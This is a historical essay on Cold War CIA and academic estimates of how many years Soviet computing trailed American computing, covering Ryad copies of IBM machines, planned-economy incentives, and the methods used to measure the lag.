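# Cold War estimates of the Soviet lag behind US computing

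## How Soviet computing fell behind and who measured the distance

From the 1950s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and a few American academics estimated how far Soviet computers trailed American ones. Most of their estimates fall between 5 and 15 years. A lag is the time by which one country trails another in a particular technology, and its size depends a good deal on the technology chosen. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), secret at the time, put the Soviet Union at least three years behind in internal memory and more than ten behind in the best magnetic storage.

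Washington wanted an estimate of the Soviet lag partly to judge weapons. American planners counted on better equipment to make up for smaller forces. Captain Mark Gilbert's *Soviet Computers and Cybernetics* (1980), a student paper for the US Army Russian Institute, listed areas where computers affected that advantage, including missile guidance, missile defence and command networks. The other reason was trade, since officials deciding whether to approve a sale needed some idea of what the buyer could already build. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) noted that technology sales to the East had been seriously disputed since the détente of the 1970s. The CIA had also just disclosed how much of this technology Soviet-bloc intelligence services were acquiring.

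The United States and its allies coordinated export controls on the Soviet bloc and China through a committee called CoCom from 1949 to 1994. According to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), CoCom's rules and separate American controls had so far kept Soviet buyers from getting the technology to mass-produce integrated circuits, the chips that hold many transistors.

The estimators sorted computers roughly by size. A mainframe is a large general-purpose machine that could serve as many as 300 to 400 users, according to the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987). A minicomputer is smaller and cheaper, and a microcomputer is a personal computer built around a processor on a chip. Supercomputers are the fastest scientific machines of their day. Peripherals, which gave the Soviets a lot of trouble, are the devices around the processor, such as disk drives, tape drives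 and printers.

### From the MESM to Ryad

The Soviet Union did not start far behind. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Seymour Goodman, 1979), an article in the journal World Politics, reports that Soviet engineers began work on the MESM in 1948 and had it running in 1951. It was the first computer in continental Europe to hold its program in memory. The British EDSAC had done so in 1949 and two American machines in 1950. According to Goodman, Soviet factories were also making a computer, the Strela, in series by 1953, when only two other countries had managed series production. CIA analysts writing in 1971 put the start of production in 1955, and two-year disagreements like this are common in the sources.

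The later course of Soviet computing was largely a matter of choice. American firms soon dominated the field, and the other industrial countries outside the Soviet bloc adapted by letting them take a share of their home markets and keeping in close touch with American research. Soviet leaders preferred what Goodman called a "distant relationship". Their engineers read the Western journals, but the country bought few Western machines (the first, a British Elliott 802, arrived in 1959), entered hardly any joint ventures and restricted its own specialists' travel. Goodman defined technology transfer as the passing of know-how to design, build and use a product. Selling the product counts only if the product itself reveals some of that know-how, a distinction that recurred in later arguments over exports. By limiting personal contact, the Soviet authorities restricted a very effective way of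 passing on know-how.

Office work was another factor. In both countries the first computers did scientific and engineering calculations. American manufacturers discovered, more or less by accident, that businesses and government departments wanted digital computers for handling records. Their forecasts, including IBM's, had badly underestimated this market. Record-keeping needs big memories, good printers and reliable storage, so customers pushed the industry to build them. The Soviet Union had no comparable business-machine industry and no salesmen visiting offices. Its engineers tended to prefer analog computers, which represent quantities as voltages or currents and suited the equations they needed to solve. In the late 1950s Soviet academics became very enthusiastic about cybernetics, the science of controlling complex systems, including whole societies, but the people who controlled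 investment mostly ignored them. According to Goodman, neither the academics nor those who controlled investment took much interest in the plain printers and simple programming languages that let people with little training use a computer for "dull applications".

Priorities, more than ability, may also explain the late Soviet move to transistors. American manufacturers had stopped making vacuum-tube computers by the early 1960s. The M-20, a tube machine that the Soviet military used, went into production in 1958 or 1959, and its transistor version, the M-220, did not appear until late 1964. IBM built over 14,000 of its transistorised 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. Goodman argued that Soviet commanders knew what their American counterparts had, could have got better machines sooner by pressing for them, and so must have decided not to. He cited no document for this, but it is a reasonable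 inference from the military's power to get what it wanted. If he was right, a lag in years partly reflects the Soviet leadership's priorities, not just the ability of Soviet engineers.

The leadership's view changed during the 1960s as growth slowed, the share of clerical workers rose, and the military began to see that a small, isolated industry could not keep up. Planners now needed a family of compatible machines, so that a program written for a small railway yard's computer would also run on the larger computer at a bigger yard. A Soviet attempt, the Ural-10 series of 1965, was hard to program and poor at data processing. IBM announced its own compatible family, System/360, in 1964 and had built more than 35,000 of the machines by 1970.

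The Soviet Union decided to model its next mainframes on System/360 and built them jointly with its allies in CEMA, the bloc's economic organisation, also called Comecon. The mainframes were named the Unified System, or ES, and were commonly known as Ryad, from the Russian for "row" or "series".

Sources disagree on when the decision was made. The official history gives December 1969, when six countries signed an agreement. CIA analysts in 1987 gave 1967, the year of the first public statement. Wade Holland (1974) wrote in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, a journal of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that a top official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the plan to the journal almost exactly ten years earlier. That would be about 1964, some three years before the journal first appeared, so Holland may have misremembered the date slightly. The dates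 probably differ because the idea, the programme and the treaty came in different years.

Not all the Soviet Union's allies wanted to copy the IBM 360. Some argued for a CEMA design out of national pride, Poland had its own line based on British machines, and Romania looked to France. East Germany was already copying IBM and pressed for the 360, and IBM's enormous stock of software helped decide the choice in its favor. Prototypes of the small ES-1020 appeared in 1971. The factory in Minsk made a first small batch and had the machines back for redesign within two months. Most of the range did not go on show in Moscow until May 1973. Goodman estimated that the copy took as long as IBM had needed for the original, while the CIA's 1987 team thought it took longer.

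### What copying meant

Goodman described the Ryad computers as a functional duplication of IBM's. They had the same instruction set (the basic operations a processor understands) and the same connections between major units, so they could run IBM's programs, but the circuits, mechanical parts and manufacturing methods were the bloc's own. Goodman noted that nobody had copied a major computer system down to interchangeable components. The usual term for such a machine is "functional equivalent," which means that it does the same job as another, and often runs its software, without being a part-for-part copy.

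Compatibility with IBM software was tested directly at least once. In 1975 Control Data, an American manufacturer, bought an ES-1040, the East German model, and loaded it with programs written for the IBM 360/40. Gilbert reported that they ran without any changes. This compatibility was very valuable, because IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars writing the software and the West had no practical way to withhold it. Thousands of IBM sites around the world had copies, and several CEMA countries had bought 360s legally.

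Copying a Western design did not always let the bloc use Western software. The Soviet SM-3 and SM-4 minicomputers ran software from the American firm Digital Equipment without modification. The SM-1 and SM-2 followed a Hewlett-Packard design but could not run Hewlett-Packard's programs. CIA analysts in 1985 considered this an unusual sort of plagiarism.

Copying also caused delay, because it could not begin until the American original existed. In 1987, CIA analysts estimated that Soviet engineers needed at least three years to adapt an American chip design and get it into pilot production.

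### Why the planned economy slowed computing down

Goodman and the CIA identified much the same causes for the lag, most of which concern how the Soviet economy rewarded its managers. Both accounts are fairly favorable to Soviet science.

Soviet planners gave each computer factory its targets, suppliers and customers. If the main target was a number of central processors and peripherals were a lesser one, the manager built processors and fell behind on disk drives. Beating a target by much was unwise because this year's output could become next year's quota. Factories earned almost nothing for installing and repairing customers' machines. CIA analysts found in a 1971 memorandum that plant managers were apparently willing to relax their quality standards to reach the planned output, and the computers arrived with defects.

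An American customer who got such a machine could refuse to pay, hire a lawyer or buy from someone else next time, but a Soviet customer took what the plan delivered. Complaints therefore had little effect on the next design. The CIA's 1987 paper describes some bad cases. The Noril'sk mining combine spent over a year just getting a supplier to accept an order for an automated accounting system, and succeeded only after the two ministries above them agreed. Another enterprise received three times as many robots as it had asked for.

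A research institute typically designed a computer and a separate factory then had to make it, with little cooperation between the two as production started. Goodman, McHenry and Wolcott (1989) explained in *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union* that the Academy of Sciences had a history of designing machines that were hard to manufacture in quantity, and that the industrial ministries often had to rework large parts of a design before they could build it. Secrecy made this worse, because institutes whose work had possible military uses could not freely share it and unknowingly duplicated each other's work. Most people had no access to a computer. CNN Money (1985) reported that nearly every computer in the country was kept under close guard in a state institution.

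A new model required new suppliers, new equipment and retrained staff. If any of these caused trouble, the manager could not raise prices or change suppliers to compensate, so it was safer to keep making the old model. CIA analysts described a machine-tool plant at Ivanovo whose manager modernised it without waiting for full approval from his ministry. The plant became perhaps the most advanced of its kind in the country, but it lost 2 million rubles in incentive funds and half its staff, even as officials held it up as a model. Managers of computer factories could see from such a case that modernising was risky.

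Poor peripherals held back Soviet computing. Holland (1967) reported in *Soviet Cybernetics* that input and output devices broke down nearly every day, and that a tape recorded on one machine could not be read on another. These problems came from years of neglect of precision mechanics and office machines. The CIA's economists pointed out in 1971 that bad peripherals also slowed work on new processors, because engineers could hardly test a processor at full speed when the equipment feeding it kept failing. Service was also poor, so users repaired their own computers and altered the circuits, until programs written for one machine would not run on another of the same model. As a result, most computer centres wrote their own software from scratch.

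Soviet writers said the same things in print, which matters because the Americans were describing a rival and may have been biased. Gilbert collected the Soviet complaints, including a 1971 Pravda article that compared buying a computer with too little memory to ordering a six-cylinder car and getting one with two. The causes of the lag did not affect everyone equally. The party could force resources into a favoured project, which is why Ryad was a large improvement on the Ural-10. Military and security users did not put up with bad service. An estimate of the lag based on what ordinary users had may therefore overstate it for the users Washington worried about most.

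### Who did the estimating, and from what

The CIA's figures came from several offices. Economists wrote the 1971 memorandum, science and weapons analysts wrote the 1985 paper, and specialists on the Soviet economy and its defence industries wrote the 1987 paper. The economists estimated production from fragmentary reports of output or known installations, whichever gave the higher number, and filled the gaps by "a great deal of interpolating". Western visitors had also told them what they saw inside Soviet computer plants.

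The CIA's 1985 team relied heavily on open sources. They read Soviet technical literature and catalogues, gathered export brochures, and used what appeared at trade fairs, such as a non-working Nairi-41 minicomputer displayed at Leipzig in 1983. Émigrés told them that the big Elbrus computer was meant for missile defence. The team also had evaluations of a Soviet microprocessor that an American firm had received in 1978. It seems to have had little hardware to examine. The analysts admitted that nobody had confirmed any of the specifications of Ryad-2, the second generation of the mainframes, by direct access to a machine, and they thought the published values too optimistic. The declassified text mentions no captured computers, but censors cut many passages, some of them where a sentence would name its source.

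Outside government, RAND published Soviet Cybernetics Review from 1967 to 1974, at first under another title. It carried unclassified translations, commentary and news. The best-known academics in the field were Seymour Goodman, a physicist by training who became a professor of management information systems at the University of Arizona, and his colleagues William McHenry, who held a similar post at Georgetown University, and Peter Wolcott, a doctoral student in Goodman's department and probably Goodman's own student. They relied on the Soviet literature and on what visitors could see. Goodman wrote that the installations Americans got to visit were clearly better than average, and that nobody outside could say how they compared with the high-priority ones.

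The academics and the CIA were thus reading many of the same kinds of publication, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate sources. Their figures also sometimes differ widely. The CIA's 1971 tables list 200 M-20 and M-220 computers by the end of 1970, while Goodman put the total at perhaps 3,000 over about 15 years of production. A few extra years cannot explain that gap. The military used these machines, so the CIA may have missed some of them, but that is a guess. Gilbert dated the BESM-6, the main Soviet scientific computer, to 1957, some seven or eight years too early. That error is as long as many of the lags people were trying to measure. The CIA's 1985 figures relied on the dates when customers first received each machine, which Goodman and colleagues warned were "often difficult to determine".

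## Measuring the lag by matching delivery dates

CIA analysts got most of their 1985 figures by subtracting one first-delivery date from another:

lag = year of first Soviet delivery − year of first US delivery of the functional equivalent

For example, they dated the K580, a Soviet version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor, to 1978 and the original to 1973, a lag of five years. The method suited the evidence they had, because analysts could find dates in catalogues and newspapers without getting hold of the machine. The extent of Soviet copying also helped, because a copy usually has an obvious American counterpart.

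The analysts used only civilian products, which they believed were a fair guide to what the Soviet military could do with general-purpose computers. There are reasons to doubt this. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) reported that the military had first pick of the better integrated circuits. It also estimated that Ryad mainframes made up only about 17 percent of the value of Soviet computer production in 1975. Much of the rest was specialised military and industrial equipment. The 1985 team thought that the most powerful Soviet computer of the late 1970s may have been the M-10, which its designer described in print in May 1979. He gave its speed as over 5 million operations per second, when the fastest Ryad available to customers managed about 1 million. But the team had no evidence of a Soviet microprocessor in any particular weapon, so the military was not obviously ahead in everything.

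The table gives the CIA team's results. The last column shows what the analysts compared, which varied more than the formula suggests.

| Technology | US lead in years | What the analysts compared |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 | First production of chips of the same capacity |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 | Soviet copies and their American originals |
| Minicomputers (16-bit) | 4–6 | First installation of Soviet and American models |
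| Mainframes | 7–8 | First deliveries of the Ryad and IBM families |
| Software | 5–10 | A general judgement on large multiuser and real-time systems |
| High-performance disks | About 10 | A Soviet 200-megabyte drive and IBM's equivalent |
| Tape drives | 18 | The bloc's best drives in 1984 and IBM's of 1966 |
| Supercomputers | No Soviet machine yet | First US commercial delivery in 1976 |

The 18-year lag for tape drives stands out from the other estimates. The best drives in the Soviet bloc packed 1,600 bits into an inch of tape, and IBM had first released similar ones in 1966. The analysts seem to have subtracted 1966 from 1984, the last year their information covered. The formula calls for the year in which the bloc first delivered such a drive, which they did not give. They therefore measured the age of the best equipment available, which grows by a year every year until something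 better arrives. Calculated the same way, the lag for the Ryad-2 mainframes in 1984 would have been 13 or 14 years, since they followed a family that IBM brought out in 1970 and 1971. So the 18 years for tape drives and the 7–8 for mainframes are not comparable, and tape drives were probably not as exceptional as they look.

### The Ryad mainframes

Mainframes are the best case for checking the method because several CIA papers dated the same machines. IBM began producing System/360 in 1964–65, and the first Ryads reached customers around 1972. IBM's next family, System/370, appeared in 1970–71, and the first Ryad-2 machines followed in 1977 and 1978. The CIA team put the lag at seven to eight years for both generations. By this measure, the Soviet bloc's lag in mainframes held steady during the 1970s.

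The measured lag depends on what counts as a delivery. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) traces the early history of the small ES-1020. Soviet engineers had a prototype as early as 1970, and it passed its acceptance tests in 1971. Customers reportedly received a "first batch" in early 1972, but it soon went back to Minsk for redesign. In mid-1973 a few users were still testing the machine. Counting from 1965, the lag is five years to the prototype, seven to the first batch, and more than eight to a machine that customers had accepted.

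The CIA's papers gave different estimates of the lag. The 1977 paper put the start of serial production in late 1972 and described that as nearly 10 years after comparable Western equipment. That figure is hard to reconcile with the dates, because IBM had not yet announced System/360 in late 1962. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) put the lag at about seven years for the mid-1970s, close to the later estimate.

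The 1985 team then added about four years to its estimate of the mainframe lag, for a total of 11 or 12 years, to account for quantity, quality and the performance that ordinary users got for their money. The team did not explain how it arrived at four years, and there is no obvious way to convert a shortage or a breakdown into years. It adjusted its other figures more vaguely, by "several more years".

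Some correction for low early production was clearly justified. The CIA estimated in 1977 that Soviet factories made 10 Ryads in 1971, 35 in 1972, 175 in 1973, 450 in 1974 and 700 in 1975. A first delivery in 1972 thus meant a few dozen machines for a very large country. Counting from 1974, when production reached several hundred a year, would make the lag nine or 10 years. The whole bloc made about 1,700 Ryads between 1971 and 1975, although a senior Soviet planning official had hinted at 12,000 to 15,000.

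Price is another reason. In 1973 the CIA converted the price of an ES-1030 at the official exchange rate and got about $1.24 million, compared with about $250,000 for the roughly equivalent IBM 360/40. The official rate was a poor guide to real costs, so the fivefold difference is only a rough indication. The analysts attributed the high price to the cost of building prototypes, which should have fallen as production grew. But the price was about 900,000 rubles in 1973 and 920,000 in the 1977 paper, by which time factories had made hundreds of the machines.

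The four Ryad models that the CIA economists compared with IBM's fell short of their designers' plans, but they were not bad matches for the originals, at least in memory. The economists found that Ryads typically had only about a quarter of the planned memory, but the designers had aimed well above IBM's models. The ES-1020 was supposed to have up to 256,000 characters of memory and typically had 64,000, which was the most that IBM offered on the 360/30, its nearest counterpart. The other three models also ended up within the range of their IBM counterparts.

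The right figure depends on the type of user. The 1985 team thought the Soviet Union was making enough Ryad-2 machines for priority users, such as important military and industrial projects. Seven to eight years may be about right for those users, while 11 or 12 years applies to an ordinary factory that had to wait for a machine.

### Choosing the American counterpart

An analyst has to choose which American product to match with a Soviet one, and the choice can change the estimated lag by several years. The CIA team paired nine Soviet microprocessors with American ones. The gaps ran from three years to seven, and six of the nine fell within the published range of four to six. Three of the Soviet chips dated from 1983. By the team's dates, they were versions of Intel chips from 1976, 1977 and 1979, so the Soviet lag in microprocessors in 1983 was seven, six or four years, depending on the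 pair used.

The smallest of these lags is arguably the right measure of how recent an American design Soviet factories could reproduce. However, the 1979 chip, the 8088, was a close variant of the 1977 8086, so reproducing it probably took little further work. Any single pair is weak evidence of the overall lag.

The SM-4 minicomputer's lag also depends on which American machine it is matched with, though only by a year. It trailed Digital Equipment's PDP-11/40 by five years and the PDP-11/34A by four. The CIA analysts knew that the SM-4 of the early 1980s was a copy of the 34A, but they suspected that the original SM-4 had copied the older 11/40. Each match may therefore be correct for a different version of the SM-4.

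Choosing which American machine to compare is harder when the Soviet one was not a direct copy. The Ural-10 series, the Soviet Union's first attempt at a compatible family, went into production in 1965, at essentially the same time as System/360. Matching the two gives a lag of about zero. Goodman argued that the Ural's real counterpart was IBM's 1400 series, which had appeared in quantity in 1960–61. The Ural machines were not close copies of the 1400s, but they were technically much nearer to them than to System/360. He also thought that Soviet officials had probably approved the Ural family in 1961 or 1962 because the 1400s were selling so well. His match gives a lag of four or five years. It is more convincing, but it depends on an expert's judgement of the machines as well as their dates.

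A late machine can also be reclassified into a later product family. Soviet designers planned the ES-1060 as the largest of the first Ryads, roughly comparable to IBM's 360/75 of 1966–67. Its fast circuits overheated, and it did not reach customers until about 1978, by which time it counted as a Ryad-2. It was 11 or 12 years late compared with the 360/75, but seven or eight compared with System/370. Reclassifying the machine removed from the calculation a delay that had made the original Ryad programme look worse.

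The lag in disks depends on which country's drive is counted. The 10-year figure is based on the Soviet Union's announcement of a 200-megabyte drive about 10 years after IBM's equivalent. Bulgaria, the bloc's disk specialist, had begun making a comparable drive in small numbers about four years before that announcement. Ryad installations routinely mixed equipment from several countries, so the Bulgarian drive counts too, and the lag for the bloc as a whole was about six years.

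Even a good match is seldom exact. In 1980, CIA analysts found that no Ryad had quite the same arithmetic and storage characteristics as any IBM model. Hungarian programmers could not run an IBM 360 program on a Soviet-designed ES-1020, although the East German ES-1040 had run IBM's software unmodified. The ES-1040 was also somewhat faster than the IBM 360/50, its approximate counterpart, and used a newer type of integrated circuit. The formula treats both machines as equivalent to their IBM originals, although arguably the ES-1020 was worse than its original and the ES-1040 was better.

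### Products with no Soviet equivalent

The lag cannot be calculated from delivery dates until the Soviet product exists. In late 1984 the Soviet Union had no machine in the class of the Cray-1, which American customers had first received in 1976. The CIA team expected the first Soviet supercomputer in 1985 at the earliest, which implied a lag of at least nine years.

The Soviet Elbrus-1 was a large computer designed for up to 10 processors. The 1985 team thought it resembled the Burroughs B-6700, an American machine from 1970, while Goodman thought it was modeled on the Burroughs B7700. Soviet factories had been building the Elbrus-1 since about 1979, so by the team's comparison it was about nine years behind. But nobody considered the B-6700 a rival to the Cray-1, so that lag doesn't show how long the Soviet Union would take to match the Cray-1.

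A chart of matched pairs would leave out tape drives that stored 6,250 bits per inch, because the Soviet bloc had nothing comparable in 1984. American customers had been using these drives since 1973, so the lag was at least 11 years and still growing.

The method covers only the American products that Soviet engineers had managed to match, so an average of the pairs will tend to understate the lag. It also leaves out Soviet designs with no American original, such as the K587 microprocessor, but the analysts mentioned far fewer of these, so their omission is unlikely to cancel the bias.

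### What a first delivery leaves out

By delivery date, the Soviet Union was only four to six years behind in microprocessors. But a first delivery shows only that a country can make a product, not that customers can get one or that it works reliably. An American market research firm estimated that companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA team suspected, from fragmentary information, that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000.

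Minicomputers were also scarce in the Soviet Union. Digital Equipment had installed almost 100,000 PDP-11s worldwide by the end of 1981, after about a decade of production, or roughly 10,000 a year. In 1979 Soviet managers were having trouble with yield (the share of output that works) and reliability on the production line for the SM series, the country's main minicomputer. They hoped to be making 1,000 machines a year by 1982.

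Small production runs may also have slowed the technology itself. American chip makers said their enormous output helped them quickly find the manufacturing steps that caused most rejects. A Soviet factory making a hundredth as many chips would take much longer to find the same faults. If so, low output was a cause of the lag as well as a separate shortfall, because a shortage of chips in one generation can delay the next.

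Counting machines can also mislead. The CIA team estimated that Soviet factories had built five to 10 Elbrus computers a year since 1979. Cray Research delivered about as many, an average of seven supercomputers a year between 1976 and 1984, but its machines were not equivalent to the Elbrus.

Soviet weapons could work despite unreliable computers. To compensate for poor reliability, designers put three computers on each intercontinental missile, while the American Minuteman had one. Individual computers failed in flight tests, but by 1985 the CIA knew of no test that had failed because of the onboard computers as a group. A lag of several years in component quality may therefore have made the missiles heavier and more expensive without preventing them from working.

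### The forecast for 1986

The 1985 CIA team expected the American lead to grow by one to three years in all major computer technologies by 1986, mainly because American microelectronics and methods of packaging components were more advanced and Soviet peripherals were poor. The analysts expected the Soviets to produce better memory chips and microprocessors, a third generation of Ryads, and probably their first supercomputer within about three years, but they expected American and Japanese companies to advance faster.

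Their minicomputer forecast shows how the lag could grow. Digital Equipment had introduced its first VAX, a more powerful 32-bit minicomputer, in 1978, and the analysts expected a Soviet equivalent by the end of 1985, seven years later. The lag they had found for 16-bit machines was four to six years, so this was an increase of one to three years. They did not say whether they had derived the general forecast this way. They also expected Soviet engineers to copy a later, simpler VAX, whose processor needed four circuit boards instead of the first model's 23. Matching the Soviet machine to that later model would shorten the measured lag and remove much of the predicted growth.

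The forecast has the lag growing by three years between late 1984 and the end of 1986, a period of just over two years. If the lag means the age of the best Soviet equipment, as it did for tape drives, it cannot grow by more than a year each year. If it is measured by matching delivery dates, it can grow faster, because one very late copy can raise the figure by several years at once. The forecast is difficult to check without knowing which products the analysts had in mind for each technology.

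CIA analysts had already predicted a growing lag in 1980, when they expected the bloc's general-purpose computers of the late 1980s to be comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. This implies a lag of about 15 years. The forecast was about the machines people would be using, so the 1985 assessment's estimate of seven to eight years neither confirms nor refutes it.

The 1985 team thought that buying complete factories or detailed production know-how from the West or Japan could narrow a particular gap, at least for a while. It also thought a breakthrough in a field where the Soviet Union was investing heavily, such as optical storage, could make up for some Soviet weaknesses in missile defence and reconnaissance. The team put the chances of such a breakthrough at about even.

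## Measuring capacity and use instead of dates

Delivery dates don't show how fast a country's best machines run, how much computing power it has in total, or how people use it. CIA analysts and outside specialists also tried to assess these, mostly in the later 1980s. Some of their results are ratios, which have to be converted into years before they can be compared with the delivery dates.

### The speed of the best machines

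In May 1986 CIA analysts completed *Soviet Quest for Supercomputing Capabilities*. Its key judgments appear with comments by Clarence Smith in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, a collection of declassified reports. The analysts thought the Soviet Union had no true supercomputer. They judged its best scientific machines at least 20 times slower than Western ones and put the lag in large-scale scientific computing at about 10 years. They were virtually certain that the lag would remain at least five years through 2000, and thought 10 to 15 years more likely.

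Speed has a clear advantage over delivery dates because it can be compared even when a US machine has no Soviet equivalent.

It is hard to know which speed to use when comparing computers. Manufacturers usually quote a peak speed, the most operations per second that the hardware can perform under ideal conditions. Goodman and colleagues listed peaks of 1 million instructions per second for the old BESM-6, 12 million for the Elbrus-1, 125 million for the Elbrus-2 and 200 million for the PS-2000, the fastest Soviet machine then in series production. By this measure the PS-2000 was 200 times as fast as the BESM-6, but it reached that speed by having up to 64 processing units perform the same operation on different data, which suits only some problems. It was also hard to program, and it worked with 24-bit numbers where the BESM-6 used 50 bits. The PS-2000 was used in geology, but it might have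 been of little use to a physicist with a different sort of problem.

CIA analysts considered the claimed Soviet speeds greatly exaggerated. They suspected that the claims were meant to convince Western governments that the Soviet Union already had powerful computers, so that those governments might see less point in restricting exports. The analysts also counted poor reliability and small memories against the Soviet machines, which peak speed does not measure.

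In the same report, the analysts also expected the top Soviet institutes to take 10 to 15 years to get equipment comparable to what the best American national laboratories had in 1986. The 10-year lag was the time since Western machines had been as slow as the Soviet machines of 1986, while this forecast was the time Soviet machines would need to become as fast as the Western machines of 1986. The two figures would be equal if Soviet speeds grew as quickly as Western speeds had, so the analysts seem to have expected somewhat slower growth.

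### Total computing power, and turning a ratio into years

Another measure is installed capacity, the total computing power of the machines a country has in place. *Total Soviet Computing Power*, a 12-page CIA memorandum of September 1986, seems to have been about this. It is listed in *The Princeton Collection* (2001), a CIA index of declassified papers.

Installed capacity is the number of machines of each model multiplied by that model's speed, added up over all models. Outsiders had poor figures for both, so their estimates were bound to be rough. The high end of the CIA's 1985 guess at Soviet microprocessor output was ten times the low end. Even for the Elbrus-1, a large and conspicuous computer, Goodman and colleagues could only say in 1989 that between 10 and 50 might be in use.

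To turn a ratio into a lag, suppose that American capacity doubles at a steady rate. If the Soviet Union has half the American level, it is one doubling behind. If it has a quarter, it is two doublings behind. In general:

lag = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ ratio)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the Soviet and US levels. At 10 percent of the US level, the Soviet Union would be 3.3 doublings behind, which is a lag of 6.6 years if the doubling time is two years. The table applies the formula to the CIA's factor of 20 in speed, or 5 percent, and to two hypothetical shares of installed capacity. The doubling times are also assumed, and the results are illustrations, not CIA estimates.

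| Soviet level as a share of the American or Western one | Lag if capacity doubles every 1.5 years | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (hypothetical share of capacity) | 5.0 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| 5% (speed of the best scientific machines) | 6.5 years | 8.6 years | 13.0 years |
| 1% (hypothetical share of capacity) | 10.0 years | 13.3 years | 19.9 years |

Two years is a plausible doubling time for speed. The supercomputing analysts estimated that Soviet machines were slower by a factor of at least 20 and lagged by about 10 years, which implies that Western speeds had doubled at least once every 2.3 years.

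With a two-year doubling time, a tenfold error in estimating capacity changes the formula's result by 6.6 years. An analyst who estimated the Soviet share at 10 percent when it was 1 percent would report a lag of 6.6 years instead of 13.3.

A more awkward problem is that installed capacity and top speed need not double at the same rate. A country's installed capacity grows both when computers get faster and when people buy more of them. American businesses bought 84,000 minicomputers in 1985 and only 2,000 mainframes, according to the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987), which reports the findings of a conference of outside experts, including Goodman. Sales of personal computers were also growing quickly. American installed capacity therefore probably doubled faster than the speed of the best machines, and a given ratio of American to Soviet capacity would then represent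 a lag of fewer years.

Counting computers is easier than adding up their power, but a count gives a tiny computer the same weight as a huge one. CIA economists estimated in the 1971 memorandum that the Soviet Union made about 800 computers in 1970 and the United States about 16,000. Their totals for 1955 to 1969 were 5,200 and about 90,000. Soviet output was 5 or 6 percent of US output in both periods, but the ratio of computing power may have been quite different.

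Counts of computers can be badly misleading. *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman 1989), a National Defense University book by US Marine officer David Wellman, compared the 38,425,000 American computers in operation at the end of 1987 with Soviet plans to produce tens of thousands a year, and concluded that production differed by three orders of magnitude. But the American figure is a stock built up over many years, while the Soviet one is a single year's output. With a two-year doubling time, the formula converts a thousandfold difference into a lag of 20 years, which is longer than personal computers had existed.

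Wellman also quoted a Soviet estimate, from U.S. News and World Report, that American machines would do roughly 50 billion more calculations a day than Soviet ones in 1990. That figure is too small to be right and is probably missing a few zeros. A single BESM-6 running at its full million instructions per second would execute 86 billion in a day.

### What people did with the computers

Goodman had argued in 1979 that a comparison should consider the functions computers provide, such as keeping accounts or controlling a chemical plant, separately from the technological frontier. A reliable old computer can do the payroll as well as a new one, and is more useful than a new one that stands idle. He judged that the Soviet Union was by then making more machines than it could support with service, software and trained staff. If so, extra production would have raised installed capacity much more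 than it raised the amount of useful work done.

Factories are the best-documented case. The Soviet government began a large programme in the 1960s to put computers into economic management, and expected to spend 24.5 billion rubles on computing in the economy between 1966 and 1985. The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), which an outside contractor wrote, reported that after two decades fewer than 10 percent of enterprises had a computerised management system. These systems were supposed to help managers choose the best plan, but they mostly collected and processed data for accounting.

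The official count at the end of 1985 was 3,672 management systems for about 44,000 industrial enterprises. Factories added about 180 a year in the first half of the 1980s. At that rate, reaching the remaining enterprises would have taken more than 200 years. New technologies often spread slowly at first and then very quickly, but the contractor found no sign yet that adoption was speeding up.

Systems that controlled industrial processes did better, with about 520 new ones a year. The difference fits the managers' incentives. A computer that regulated a furnace posed little threat to anyone, but a management system could disrupt production while staff installed it, putting the plan at risk. Once it worked, it made it harder for the manager to hide or adjust the figures. The contractor thought managers had little reason to want one, and more computers would not have solved that problem.

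Most enterprises without their own system relied on simpler equipment. Some sent their accounts to regional statistical offices, which still ran tabulators and card sorters. The contractor judged that the computerisation of Soviet society really began in the mid-1980s.

Personal computers might have helped, but few people could get one. Wellman reported that a visitor to Moscow in 1984 heard that the Agat, a Soviet version of the Apple, cost $17,000, about ten times the price of the original. A 1986 report put its value at $5,000. High costs and poor quality led the Soviet Union to abandon mass production. Training was also slow. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985), planners did not intend to begin the main part of the national programme until 1991. The paper gave the intelligence agencies' estimate of the hardware lag as four to ten years, but that estimate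 did little to show when millions of people would know how to use computers.

Scientists were better placed than factory managers, but their experience shows how far capacity and use can diverge. Soviet factories built about 200 BESM-6s, with a combined speed of 200 million instructions per second. Two Elbrus-2s had a higher combined peak speed, and Goodman and colleagues thought three or four Elbrus-2s might be in use. An estimate based on peak speeds would therefore give those few machines more weight than every BESM-6 ever built. Yet Soviet scientists still relied mainly on the BESM-6, a 1964 design. They had plenty of software for it and could find people to repair it, while the Elbrus machines had problems that seriously undermined users' confidence. The Elbrus designers provided a special processor that ran BESM-6 programs, and Goodman and colleagues suspected that it was the most heavily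 used part of the machine at many Elbrus sites.

The same was true of networks. The Academy of Sciences had linked institutes in nine cities, but the connection between Moscow and Novosibirsk worked for about nine hours a day at 2,400 bits per second. The network had no dedicated electronic mail and had little effect on most scientists' work. Local networks within institutes were more useful because they gave a fairly large number of researchers direct access to a computer.

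The experts at the 1986 conference put the Soviet lag in information technologies at five to 10 years or more, and agreed that the lag in using them was greater. They gave no number for the lag in use. There may not be a meaningful one, since an American factory of any earlier year had different machines from a Soviet factory and a manager with different reasons to use them.

### Whether the shortage weakened the military

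US officials cared most about weapons, and analysts disagreed about what the computing lag meant for them. The main document is a 1983 National Intelligence Estimate, a judgement coordinated among the American intelligence agencies. Its summary survives in the National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984). The agencies judged that Soviet military technology was generally about five years behind the West and that Soviet computing was five to 15 years behind. They expected the computing lag to keep hampering missile defence, antisubmarine warfare, aircraft and command systems.

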